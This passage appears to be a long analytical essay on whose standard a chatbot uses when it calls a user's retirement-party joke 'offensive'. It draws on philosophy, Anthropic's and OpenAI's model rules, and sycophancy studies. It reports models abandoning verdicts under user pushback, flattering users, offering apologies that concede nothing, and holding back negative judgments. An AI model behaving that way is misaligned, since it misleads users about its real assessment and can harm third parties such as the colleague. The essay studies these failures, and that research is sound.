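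The public can also agree with a model's standard without controlling it. An article in Lawfare leaves open whether outsiders who examine Claude's constitution will have any real authority to change it. If they don't, the public's standard affects Claude's verdicts only as far as Anthropic allows.

A contextualist can let the standard vary between conversations. With a human speaker, though, the speaker's intention usually helps settle which standard applies. We can ask the guest whether she meant that *she* minds or that people here will. A model will also answer that question, but philosophers disagree about whether it meant anything by its original verdict.

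### Does a chatbot mean anything by "offensive"?

*Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, makes the best-known argument that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. It defines meaning as a relation between language and what speakers intend to communicate. Bender and Koller imagine two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually starts impersonating one of the islanders. Its small talk is convincing, but when a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never connected the word "bear" or "stick" with anything.

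Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reply to this kind of argument in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* They draw on a philosophical tradition that holds that what a word refers to depends partly on its history. Someone who believes only false things about a mathematician can still use his name to refer to him, because the name reached her through a chain of people who were talking about him. The text a model trains on has the same kind of history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that this may be enough for a model's words to refer to things in the world, even if the model has never had direct contact with those things.

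The octopus example concerns a system that has only ever had access to text, while current models also take in images and can act through software. This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because Bender and Koller could still ask what the model intends to communicate.

Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right that a model's "offensive" means what everybody else's does, that shared meaning may not determine whose standard the model's verdict expresses. The word "I" also has a shared meaning, but someone who finds "I'm hungry" on a scrap of paper can't tell from that meaning alone who is hungry. If contextualists are right about "offensive", a model could inherit the word from the rest of us and still need something in its own situation to supply the standard.

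### Who answers for a verdict?

People are normally held responsible for the claims they make. Others can ask for reasons, complain if a claim was false, and trust the speaker less next time. In *AI Assertion*, the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that a system can assert things only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the people it deals with can sanction it. A model that has had only its first stage of training fails the first condition because it merely continues text. Further training for accuracy may enable a model to meet that condition, but Butlin and Viebahn think it still fails the second.

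Users do have ways to express displeasure. They can click the thumbs-down button or cancel a subscription, and the company may use their complaints to train the next version. It is hard to see this as a sanction on the model that gave the answer. The user's low rating might make a later model more careful about jokes, but the one that called his joke offensive loses nothing that it evidently cares about. (Someone who thinks that models do care about such things would disagree, and would then have a reason to count them as speakers.)

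If models don't assert, MacFarlane's rules about what speakers may assert and must retract don't bind them. The dispute over standards remains, because people can assess a sentence that nobody asserted. If a faulty machine labels a jar "contains nuts", the label is true or false depending on what is in the jar. The user can likewise ask whether "the joke is offensive" is true. But unless he can find someone who is answerable for the words, he can't make the usual assumption that they express that person's standard.

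A company might be answerable for what its chatbot says. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger had relied on the airline's chatbot, which wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. As the Canadian tribunal understood it, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate him. Butlin and Viebahn allow for assertions by proxy, which a person or organisation makes through a machine, and an airline's statement of its own refund policy looks like a good example.

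An airline has a refund policy, and its chatbot's job is to report it. The verdict "The joke is offensive" is much harder to attribute to the company behind the model, since OpenAI, for example, presumably has no view about a joke that nobody there has read. A company may be liable for the effects of a verdict even if the verdict doesn't express the company's standard. Similarly, a shop may have to pay when a shelf falls on a customer, though the shop wasn't asserting anything through the shelf.

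The user often has to answer for the verdict. If he tells the joke on Friday and it goes badly, telling the colleague that the chatbot said it was fine will not excuse him.

### Tasting the chili and hearing the joke

A different worry is that only speakers with the right experience can appropriately make some claims. If a friend tells you that the chili is delicious, you will assume that she has tasted it, and "It's delicious, but I haven't tried it" sounds wrong. Philosophers and linguists call this the *acquaintance inference*. "The chili isn't delicious" also suggests that the speaker has tried it. But the inference disappears when the speaker hedges, so someone who has only seen the queue for the chili can still say "The chili must be delicious".

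Dilip Ninan, in *Taste Predicates and the Acquaintance Inference* (2014), explores the idea that people should assert only what they know, and that nobody can know how something tastes without tasting it. If that is right, a model that calls a recipe delicious claims knowledge it can't have. Few users will be misled, because they know the model can't taste and will probably assume it is summarising what cooks and reviewers have written.

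Does saying "it's offensive" about a joke suggest an experience that models lack? It could suggest that the speaker has read or heard the joke, or that the speaker has felt offended by it, and the two are easy to confuse.

A model that has been given the joke meets the first requirement, if there is one, at least as well as a guest who half heard it from the bar. The requirement also seems weak, because it is ordinary to say "What he said was offensive. My sister told me about it," but not "The chili was delicious. My sister told me about it."

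The second requirement seems weaker still. "It's offensive, though it doesn't offend me" makes sense, and people who are hard to offend often say such things. By contrast, "It's delicious, though I don't like it" needs a good deal of explaining. These judgments rest on how the sentences sound, and an experiment might not confirm them, but they fit the earlier point that "offensive" often means that a joke warrants offence, not that it has caused any.

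On that reading, calling something offensive may instead suggest that the speaker can explain why it is. A manager might say, "The joke is offensive. I can't see anything wrong with it myself, but personnel told me it was." He has read the joke and doesn't have to be upset by it, but he can't explain what makes it offensive. A model usually can, for example by saying that the joke makes thirty years of work sound like a museum exhibit. It is harder to know whether that reason produced the model's verdict, though the same is true of people.

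A model most strongly suggests that it has feelings when its wording is personal. "I find that offensive" describes a reaction, and a model that writes it claims more than it can easily support. The model can avoid most of this difficulty by wording its verdict as a prediction about the person affected. "That would probably hurt her" requires evidence about her, but it doesn't require the model to have feelings.

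### What Anthropic tells Claude

Companies that write rules for models have to decide some of these questions or leave them to the model. A passage in Anthropic's January 2026 constitution is close in spirit to contextualism. It allows Claude to answer within a framework when the context makes clear that it is doing so. If someone asks what a tarot card means, Claude can explain it without discussing whether tarot predicts anything. That isn't deceptive, because nobody takes the explanation as an endorsement, and the user can always ask what Claude thinks of tarot.

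The user's question can also make clear which standard he means. If he asks whether the joke is offensive "for an office like ours", Claude can answer by the office's standard without endorsing it. If he asks whether *he* would mind a certain film, Claude could answer by his own standard.

But "offensive" differs from tarot, which everyone knows is a practice whose rules people can describe without endorsing them. A user who asks only "Is this offensive?" hasn't named a practice, and if Claude answers "yes", he may well think Claude is condemning his joke. The permission covers only clear frameworks, so Claude would have to make this one clear, perhaps by adding "for this party".

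The user can also step outside the framework by asking, "But do you think it's offensive?" A second passage then applies, which treats epistemic cowardice as a breach of honesty. Anthropic defines this as giving deliberately vague or noncommittal answers to avoid controversy or placate someone. The definition depends on the motive, so the same attributed answer can be honest in one chat and cowardly in another. "Her friends will laugh, and the older staff may wince" is useful to a man who wants to know how people will react. It is a dodge if he has plainly asked for the model's own judgment and the model predicts reactions instead to avoid annoying him. "Some people might find it offensive, and others might not" is probably a dodge in either case, because he already knew that.

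In a third passage, which points the other way, Anthropic says it wants Claude to protect users' autonomy, including by offering balanced perspectives and respecting their right to reach their own conclusions. One reason is that a model that thinks jokes about age are cruel could influence millions of people, whereas a friend with the same opinion influences only a few. The two passages are compatible if Claude explains its view and leaves the decision to the user. They give less guidance on how readily Claude should volunteer a view.

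Anthropic also mentions the user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". For example, if a user wants Claude to fix a bug in a way Claude thinks unwise, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it the user's way. By analogy, Claude could tell the user that it would cut the joke and then help him with the timing.

The analogy is imperfect because the colleague will be in the room. Anthropic distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude should follow from third parties, whose interests it should take into account. In the user's chat, the colleague is a third party. When she asks about the same joke in her own chat, she becomes the user and he becomes the third party. Claude should therefore consider both people's interests in both conversations, but it works for a different one in each. This could justify offering them different help, such as rewriting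 the joke for him or drafting a polite objection for her, but it does not obviously justify giving them opposite verdicts.

### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI revises its Model Spec more often. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 18, 2026 update clarified, among other things, how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The newest version followed on October 29. It organises the rules around values such as faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

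OpenAI's rule on objectivity is the one most relevant to the user's "it isn't." In March 2026, OpenAI explained that some defaults, such as tone, can shift with the mood of a conversation, while truthfulness and objectivity give way only to explicit instructions. It gave transparency as the reason, since an open request for a different stance lets everyone see that the stance has changed. The October version keeps this rule, according to the Taiwanese news report *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026). Users may ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't adopt one based on a guess about what they would prefer.

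A user who says "Judge it by what I find offensive" has explicitly told the model which standard to use, and a user-relative answer would follow that instruction. Saying "It isn't", even three times, gives no such instruction, so an OpenAI model would break the rule if it took the user's insistence as a sign of his standard and switched to it without saying so.

The new version complicates this slightly. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. So if the user mentioned last month that his office holds a roast for everyone who leaves, the model should presumably use that. The two rules are compatible if memory can supply facts about the party and his aims, but a change of viewpoint still needs a request. The distinction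 will sometimes be unclear, because a user who has spent a year asking only how things look from his own point of view has arguably made that request without stating it.

In its guidance on flattery, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) separated objective questions from subjective ones. On objective questions, the facts in an answer should not change with the user's phrasing, and the model should not change its stance solely to agree with the user. On subjective questions, the model could set out its interpretation and assumptions and give a thoughtful rationale. The *Model Spec* did not classify "Is this offensive?", which has both objective and subjective parts. Whether an audience will mind the content is a factual question, while whether they would be right to mind is closer to a subjective one. Stating the model's assumptions on the subjective part amounts to naming the standard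 it is applying.

The October 2026 text, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, warns against two failings. A model that aims for immediate approval doesn't help a user who has overlooked something, and a model that privately decides what he "really" wants replaces his judgment with its own. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the sender might later regret. The model can raise that possibility, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as a decision he has already made. Similarly, if a speech contains a doubtful joke, the model can mention the colleague's likely reaction and ask whether the user has thought about it, but he remains free to keep the joke.

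OpenAI is wary of moral judgments more generally. It explained in March that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be adjudicating morality on a very broad scale. It also counted it as a violation if a model asked for a tobacco company's business plan insists on an ethical justification first. Both points are about models that moralise when someone wants a task done. They don't show that a model should withhold a judgment when a user asks for one, as when a man asks whether his joke is offensive.

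In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to roast him. The model should generally go along with it, even though its defaults discourage abuse. He can waive that protection for himself, but it would be odd if he could waive it for the colleague.

Neither company's published reasoning settles whose standard "offensive" refers to when the user hasn't indicated one. The table therefore applies their general rules to a case they don't discuss.

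| Kind of answer | Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) | OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Context-fixed | Permitted if it is clear that the answer is about the party's standard | Permitted, and a new default on following relevant social norms may favour it, though that default is mainly about the model's own conduct |
| User-relative | Permitted if the question makes clear that the user wants his own standard applied | Permitted at his explicit request, but not on a guess |
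| Single-standard | Permitted, but Anthropic provides no fixed set of values to apply | Objectivity keeps the answer steady from one user to the next, but doesn't supply a threshold |
| Attributed | Permitted if it is specific, but not as a way of evading a direct question | Fits the default of objectivity well |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents agree on more than their reputations suggest. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character, but both documents would allow a model to tell the user "yes, for this party", and neither would allow it to say "no" merely to please him. Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe a set of tests at OpenAI for whether models behave this way. The documents differ most when the framework is unstated. Anthropic leaves Claude to judge whether the framework is clear enough, while OpenAI wants the user to ask.

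### The standard a model falls back on

When neither the user nor the rules supply a standard, it has to come from the model's training. Studies of earlier models suggest that the resulting defaults will be more familiar in some places than in others. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) put questions from international values surveys to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and compared the answers with those of people in many countries. All five models' answers were closest to those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

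Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic had similarly found, in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, that their model's answers most resembled opinions in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably bring the answers closer to the opinions of its speakers. A user who asks in Turkish whether his joke is offensive may therefore get an answer in Turkish based on an American standard.

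All of these models are now out of date, and newer ones may lean less or in other directions. The surveys also asked about topics such as religion, trust and authority, not about jokes. Individuals differ far more over offensive comments than countries do, so even a model whose values exactly matched those of the user's country could be much stricter or laxer than the people at his party.

Naming the setting seems to help, but not always. When Tao and colleagues told the later models to answer like a person from a given country, the answers moved closer to that country's for 71 to 81 percent of the countries and territories they tested. For the rest, the instruction did not improve the answers. A user in one of those places could describe his office carefully and still get a verdict by somebody else's standard, and he could not tell this from a "yes" alone.

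## What do models do when users challenge their verdicts?

Researchers have staged hundreds of thousands of exchanges in which a user challenges a model's answer, mostly about moral dilemmas, arithmetic and general knowledge. If the model drops its answer, they usually count that as a sign of sycophancy, but their definitions of sycophancy vary. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists several measures, including agreement with false claims, approval of what users did in personal conflicts and support for users' political views. A model could do badly on one measure and well on another.

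### Disputing an answer and stating the opposite

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) gave eleven recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 240 short stories and asked whether what the narrator did was wrong or acceptable. They then asked again after adding one line in which the user either stated the opposite verdict or only disputed the model's answer. As a control, they also asked again without the line, because models sometimes change their answers anyway. The table shows how much more often four of the models changed their verdict with the added line than in the control, in percentage points.

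| Model | User states the opposite verdict fairly confidently | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Whether a model gave way to a stated opinion barely predicted whether it gave way to a bare dispute. Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its verdicts under either. A user who says "It isn't" is stating the opposite verdict, which is closer to a stated opinion. A test that uses only "Are you sure?" could therefore make a model look steadier than it would be with this user.

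Huang and Zhang had first asked each model about every story 21 times. A user's opinion had an effect about 40 points larger when those answers were split than when they were unanimous. But even unanimous answers could change after a challenge. Claude Sonnet 5 said all 21 times that pouring water on an open wound to clean it was acceptable, then called it wrong after one confident objection. If a model's answers about the retirement joke are split, the user's objection is more likely to change its verdict than the averages in the table suggest.

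When the researchers required a yes or no answer, pressure also tended to push answers towards "no", whichever verdict "no" stood for. So a user who wanted the model to say that something wasn't offensive might succeed partly because he asked "Is this offensive?" If he had asked "Is this acceptable?", the same tendency would have worked against him.

### Do models hold on to facts more firmly?

Models that are easily talked out of moral verdicts are not always steadier on arithmetic. Huang and Zhang gave six models arithmetic problems and challenged their answers with the same objections used against their moral verdicts. On questions that each model found difficult, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed moral verdicts far more than arithmetic answers, by gaps of 61 and 65 points. But Claude Haiku 4.5 gave way on arithmetic almost everywhere, with effects of around 70 points, and Claude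 Sonnet 5 moved by 46.

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) found that models' responses to moral arguments depend on how far the position argued for is from their own. They had eight models place themselves on a seven-point scale for 78 dilemmas, then showed them arguments for other positions. When the argument favoured a position one or two points away, the models moved 30 to 50 percent of the way towards it. When it was four or more points away, they moved only 7 to 24 percent. Four of the models also answered 17 factual questions. Distance had no reliable effect on three models, and the fourth, Qwen 3.7 Max, didn't move towards the wrong answer at all. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a user may get further by saying that his joke is only slightly offensive than by denying that it is offensive.

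Models also agree more readily with both sides of a question when it is a matter of taste. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports how often a model told to act like a casual friend agreed with users who took opposite sides. On cats and dogs, it agreed with one side 100 percent of the time and the other 95 percent. On modern art the figures were 75 and 20 percent, and on the shape of the Earth, 100 and 0. Agreeing with both cat lovers and dog lovers may just be polite. Agreeing with both the user and the colleague would be more of a problem, because they have to settle what goes into one speech.

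Older models were more likely to change their answers when challenged. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which ten early models changed 46 percent of their answers when asked "are you sure?" In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues traced sycophancy partly to training on human ratings, because people sometimes preferred agreeable answers to accurate ones.

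The instructions a business gives a model still affect how it responds to challenges. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tested a model with different personas while a user repeatedly defended wrong answers to 3,160 questions. In the first two rounds, the model changed its answer on 2,728 questions with a strongly sycophantic persona and on 923 with an objective one. Two apps built on the same model could therefore respond very differently to the same objection.

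### Verdicts about toxic statements

There seems to be no study in which a user disputes a model's verdict on whether his own joke or message is offensive. The closest is *Jagged Judges* (2026), in which researchers at Meta had nine models judge content and then challenged their verdicts. In one task, the models classified 100 borderline statements about demographic groups as toxic or benign, or rated them from 1 to 5. The researchers repeated each kind of scripted challenge for up to ten turns. They also had another model invent new arguments as the conversation went on.

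| Challenge | Toxic-or-benign verdicts that changed | Ratings that changed substantially |
|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 18.8% | 10.2% |
| Counterargument | 14.4% | 11.7% |
| Appeal to an expert | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| False claim that other reviewers disagree | 25.1% | 19.3% |
| New arguments from another model | 68.6% | 62.4% |

Some of these verdicts would have changed even without a challenge. Across all the tasks, trivial edits such as adding a random string to the instructions changed between 2 and 9 percent of verdicts, depending on the model. Using borderline statements probably raised the rates too, since the scripted challenges changed a smaller share of verdicts in another task with a less selective sample.

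The models' verdicts on toxicity were among the steadier ones. When the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a text, mild doubt from the user changed 41 percent of their verdicts. That question has a factual answer, but the models had to infer it from style, so a question's difficulty may matter more than whether it is factual or evaluative. The verdicts most likely to change were also those on which the nine models had initially disagreed.

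The Meta researchers conclude that pressure usually makes judges less accurate. In the five collections with reference answers, 56 to 63 percent of the verdict changes under scripted challenges moved away from those answers. This shows a loss of accuracy, but not that the models were especially inclined to abandon correct verdicts. A judge that was initially right 60 percent of the time and changed verdicts at random would also make 60 percent of its changes in the wrong direction. Accuracy is also harder to measure for toxicity, because people may reasonably disagree with the reference answer on a borderline statement.

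The models in this study acted more like moderators than advisers. They applied a written policy to statements the challenger hadn't written, and they had no information about a party or a colleague. A user who explains that he is fond of the colleague gives the model a kind of reason that these challenges didn't include.

### Apologies that concede nothing

A model can also sound as if it has backed down when it hasn't. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examines 32,340 replies from 14 models to users who had challenged a fact, an explanation or a piece of advice. Another model classified the replies, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. The models kept their original claim in 65 percent of replies, softened it in 18 percent, abandoned it in 15 percent and replaced it with a different one in 1.5 percent. Yet 85 percent of the replies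 reassured the user in some way, for instance by praising the objection.

About a third of the replies contained an apology, and 59 percent of those still kept the original claim. Stronger challenges produced more apologies. A user who reads "I'm sorry, you make a fair point about her sense of humour" may think the model has withdrawn its "yes", when the apology was only polite.

Acknowledging a user's concern can be both polite and useful, and it doesn't require endorsing an unsupported claim. *FIGS* (2026) distinguishes the two, which many earlier tests didn't do. For example, a model can acknowledge that a user meant a joke kindly and still say that it will hurt a colleague.

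Models may also withhold a negative verdict before the user objects. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared a model's independent judgment of someone's conduct with its reply to that person. Models that judged the person to be in the wrong often left that out of the reply. Counting changed verdicts would miss these cases because the model never gave the user its verdict.

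### What agreement does to users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, studied both how often models approve of what users do and what that approval does to people. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, on three collections of messages:

| Messages | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by the models, on average |
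|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for everyday advice | 39% | 48% more than people |
| 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal acts | No figure given | 47% |

The Decoder describes a forum post in which someone asked whether it was all right to have left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

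Cheng and colleagues summarise these results as models affirming users 49 percent more often than people did. This seems to mean 49 percentage points, since people endorsed none of the forum posts and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. People's rate was zero because the researchers chose posts on which the forum had condemned the writer. The rates cover only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. For the advice requests, that was typically about 885 of each model's 3,027 replies, so the figures don't show that models approved of nearly everything.

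The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts where the forum had blamed the writer, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. The table compares the ratings, on a seven-point scale, of people who got agreement and those who got criticism.

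| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to apologise or make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a neutral tone | 2.04 higher | 1.45 lower |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 1.53 higher | 1.03 lower |
| Real conflict, in a live chat | 1.04 higher | 0.49 lower |

The effects were smallest in the live chats, the most realistic of the three. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of those who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had been told they were right. The agreeable replies also mentioned the point of view of the other person (the colleague, in the case of the joke) less often.

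People rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15 percent higher for quality, and in the first and third experiments they were 13 percent more likely to say they would use the model again. They also trusted the model more, by 6 to 8 percent for competence and 6 to 9 percent for integrity. Neither a warmer tone nor being told that the reply came from an AI reliably changed how right people felt. Some participants described the agreeable models as "objective" or "fair".

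The experiments compared agreement with criticism and had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the difference came from each. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Users may misread attributed answers in the same way. A user who reads that "some guests would mind, and others would laugh" may think the model likes his joke.

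*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) compared five degrees of validation and found that as validation increased, trust and perceived competence rose at first and then fell. Companies may therefore have a commercial reason to avoid the most blatant flattery, though perhaps not milder flattery.

### The same issue from two sides

Users can also influence an answer without objecting, by asking a question that assumes their own view. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) contains about 115,000 pairs of prompts based on Wikipedia's sections on controversies. One prompt in a pair might ask the model to explain why it believes sweatshops harm workers, and the other why it believes they are a necessary part of economic development. Another model scored whether the two answers expressed the same underlying view, from 0 (contradictory throughout)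 to 100 (completely consistent).

Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68 for consistency, GPT-4o 25 and the chat version of GPT-5 19. All of these models are now old. Refusals affect the scores, since a pair of prompts counts as fully consistent if the model refuses both and half consistent if it refuses one. Claude 3.5 Haiku got the top score of 69, but about 30 of those points came from refusals. Only about 7 of Claude Sonnet 4's points did, so most of its consistency came from its answers.

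A model with a stable view may still get a low score. "Explain why you believe" could be a request to write the best case for one side, and a model that accepts both requests may just be following instructions. It could similarly help both the user and the colleague without giving them opposite verdicts.

The language of the question can also matter. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) discusses someone who has never skied but has studied textbooks and videos. In Mizumoto's earlier survey, 68 percent of Japanese speakers said that this person knows how to ski, using the usual Japanese translation of "knows how to", compared with 19 percent of English speakers. For someone who could suddenly sing well by artificial means, without training, the figures were 17 percent of Japanese speakers and 79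 percent of English speakers. Mizumoto and colleagues conclude that the English and Japanese expressions stand for different concepts.

If they are right, a multilingual model can't both give the same answer in every language and use each word as speakers of its language do, though both rules are reasonable. Leading models seemed to follow neither rule, since their answers differed between English and Japanese and were also internally inconsistent.

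Mizumoto and colleagues did not test "offensive", but its translations could differ in similar ways. If the nearest word in some language also covers ordinary rudeness, a model might correctly call a joke offensive in that language but not in English. Different answers could also come from faults in the model, which may apply an American standard in only one of the languages or flatter users more in some languages than in others. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026), which covers 38 languages, links differences in sycophancy to how well resourced a language is and how finely the model's tokenizer splits its words. A user who gets two different answers can't tell which explanation is correct.

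### Do models keep to their published rules?

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against published rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-4.1 wrote 20 prompts for each rule, and models judged whether the answers complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84 percent of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed Google's rules 64 percent of the time. The paper gives two figures for GPT-4.1 on OpenAI's rules, 74 and 79 percent.

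These results are for models and rules that the companies have since replaced. They also depend on how the judges read each rule, and a vague rule can make a sensible answer look like a violation. Newer models weren't always better; for example, GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules less closely than GPT-4o did.

Ahmed and colleagues also note that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. SpecEval scores answers to prompts written for each rule, so it doesn't show whether a model that follows a rule at first still follows it after the user objects three times.

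### Three explanations for a changed verdict

Suppose a user asks whether a joke is offensive. The model answers "yes", the user replies "It isn't", and the model responds "You're right, it isn't." The model may have capitulated, dropping its verdict without any new reason to doubt it. It may have corrected a mistake that it found when the objection led it to recheck its answer. Or it may have switched to the user's standard and be saying, accurately, that the joke isn't offensive by that standard.

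Huang and Zhang could separate the first two in arithmetic, where the right answer is known. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers much more often than right ones. It usually wrote out the calculation again, and most of those replies ended with the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any new work, and when the user stated an opinion, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Counting only changed answers would hide this difference. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting separate rates for different kinds of change, including corrections.

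There is no answer key for whether a joke is offensive, so a test would need to vary what the user says. Researchers could first ask a model about a few hundred jokes in described settings, several times each, to see how consistent its verdicts are. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026), which tests judgments about images, gives a good reason to get a verdict before the user disagrees, which is that sycophancy is otherwise hard to tell from uncertainty. Researchers could then make identical copies of each conversation and continue each copy with a different user reply. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a model that first called the retirement joke offensive.

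| The user's reply | A model that capitulates | A model that corrects mistakes | A model that adopts the user's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It isn't." | Drops its verdict | Keeps it, unless it notices a mistake | May drop it, if it takes the denial as a clue to his standard |
| "It isn't. She wrote it herself." | Drops it | Drops it, if her authorship makes the joke inoffensive | Drops it, if authorship matters by his standard |
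| "It isn't. The party is on the third floor." | Drops it | Keeps it, unless it notices a mistake | Treats this like a bare denial |
| "It isn't. Jokes about age are never offensive." | Drops it | Keeps it | Drops it |
| "It's offensive to mock people for things they can't help. But this joke isn't offensive." | Drops it | Keeps it | Keeps it |

The last two replies are the most useful for telling whether a model has switched to the user's standard. In both, he denies that the joke is offensive, but the standard he states supports him only in the first. A model that gives way to both replies is probably responding to the denial, but if it gives way only to the first, it is probably using his standard.

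Follow-up questions would also help show whether a model has adopted the user's standard or only changed its answer because he objected. Researchers could ask whether his coworkers would mind the joke. A model that has adopted his standard should still predict that they would, because his standard doesn't change how they feel. If it now predicts that everyone will love the joke, it has changed its prediction without new evidence. Researchers could also ask about a second joke that makes fun of someone's age. That joke is also inoffensive by the user's standard, but a model that had only changed its answer because he objected might label it offensive until he objected again.

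Asking the original question in a new chat would give limited evidence of why the model changed its verdict. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) pressed small models to accept false answers to factual questions. In a follow-up, one of these models, Llama 3.2 3B, answered correctly in 16 of 46 cases when it could see the whole conversation and in 42 of 46 when the researchers removed the argument. So a model can give a false answer because of the conversation while retaining what it learned in training. But a model that had adopted the user's standard for the joke would also go back to "yes" in a new chat, because it would no longer know that standard.

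The test would also need controls. Researchers should repeat some questions without an objection, and ask both "Is it offensive?" and "Is it acceptable?" to account for a drift towards answering "no". They should also include jokes that the model first called inoffensive and have the user insist that they are offensive. A model that has only become more lenient would keep its verdict on these jokes, while one that gives in to users would change its verdicts in both directions.

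Even a well-designed test would mostly reveal tendencies. Suppose that, out of 100 verdicts on jokes, a model drops 5 when simply asked again, 20 when the user says "It isn't", 21 when the user adds an irrelevant fact, and 70 when the user adds a relevant one. Relevant facts clearly affect its verdicts, but bare denial also seems to account for about 15 changes beyond the 5 that occur when the model is simply asked again. If a user's joke were one of the 20, that chat alone would not show whether the denial caused the change.

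## Should the verdict follow the user's standard?

A model that drops its "yes" when the user objects may have switched to the user's standard on purpose. That is better than giving in, but only if the user's standard is sensible to use. The alternatives are the party's standard, a single standard for everyone, or no verdict.

### Letting the user set the standard

The speech is the user's, and he will face the consequences if it goes badly. People also differ so much in what offends them that any other standard will sometimes seem arbitrary to him. If a model pressed the same view of jokes on all its users, it might gradually make them more alike, which would be a loss even if the view were reasonable.

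Judging content by the user's standard can also help him keep to it. Suppose he believes that nobody should mock people for things they can't help, but likes his joke so much that he hasn't noticed it does that. Pointing this out may persuade him when a lecture about other people's feelings would not.

However, most people who ask whether their own joke is offensive hope to hear "no", and a model can usually find a standard that supports that answer if it looks for one. The experiments on agreeable chatbots showed that this kind of support can make people surer of themselves and less willing to apologise. A user may also state a standard that he doesn't actually use. For example, a man who says that only intentions matter may still be furious when a younger manager makes the same joke about him.

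The model can reduce these problems by saying whose standard it is applying, as in "By the rule you've just given me, no." This is honest and reminds the user that other people have other rules.

Following the user's standard does little for the colleague, though, because it considers only whether the joke's author finds it offensive. The problem is worse when the user's standard is contemptible. Kempt, Lavie and Nagel argue in *Appropriateness is all you need!* (2023) that it is morally inappropriate for a chatbot to let a user's racist statement pass without objection, even if nobody from the insulted group is present. If a white supremacist asks whether a racist joke is offensive, answering "not by your standard" would be true but would let the joke pass.

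User-relative answers therefore suit cases where the user is the only person affected, such as the man choosing a comedy special to watch alone. They can also suit a user who asks the model to judge his joke by his own standard, as long as the model mentions the people who will hear it.

### Does relativism require the model to defer?

Someone might argue on philosophical grounds that the verdict should follow the user's standard. If the truth about offensiveness varies from person to person, it can seem presumptuous for a model to tell the user that he is wrong.

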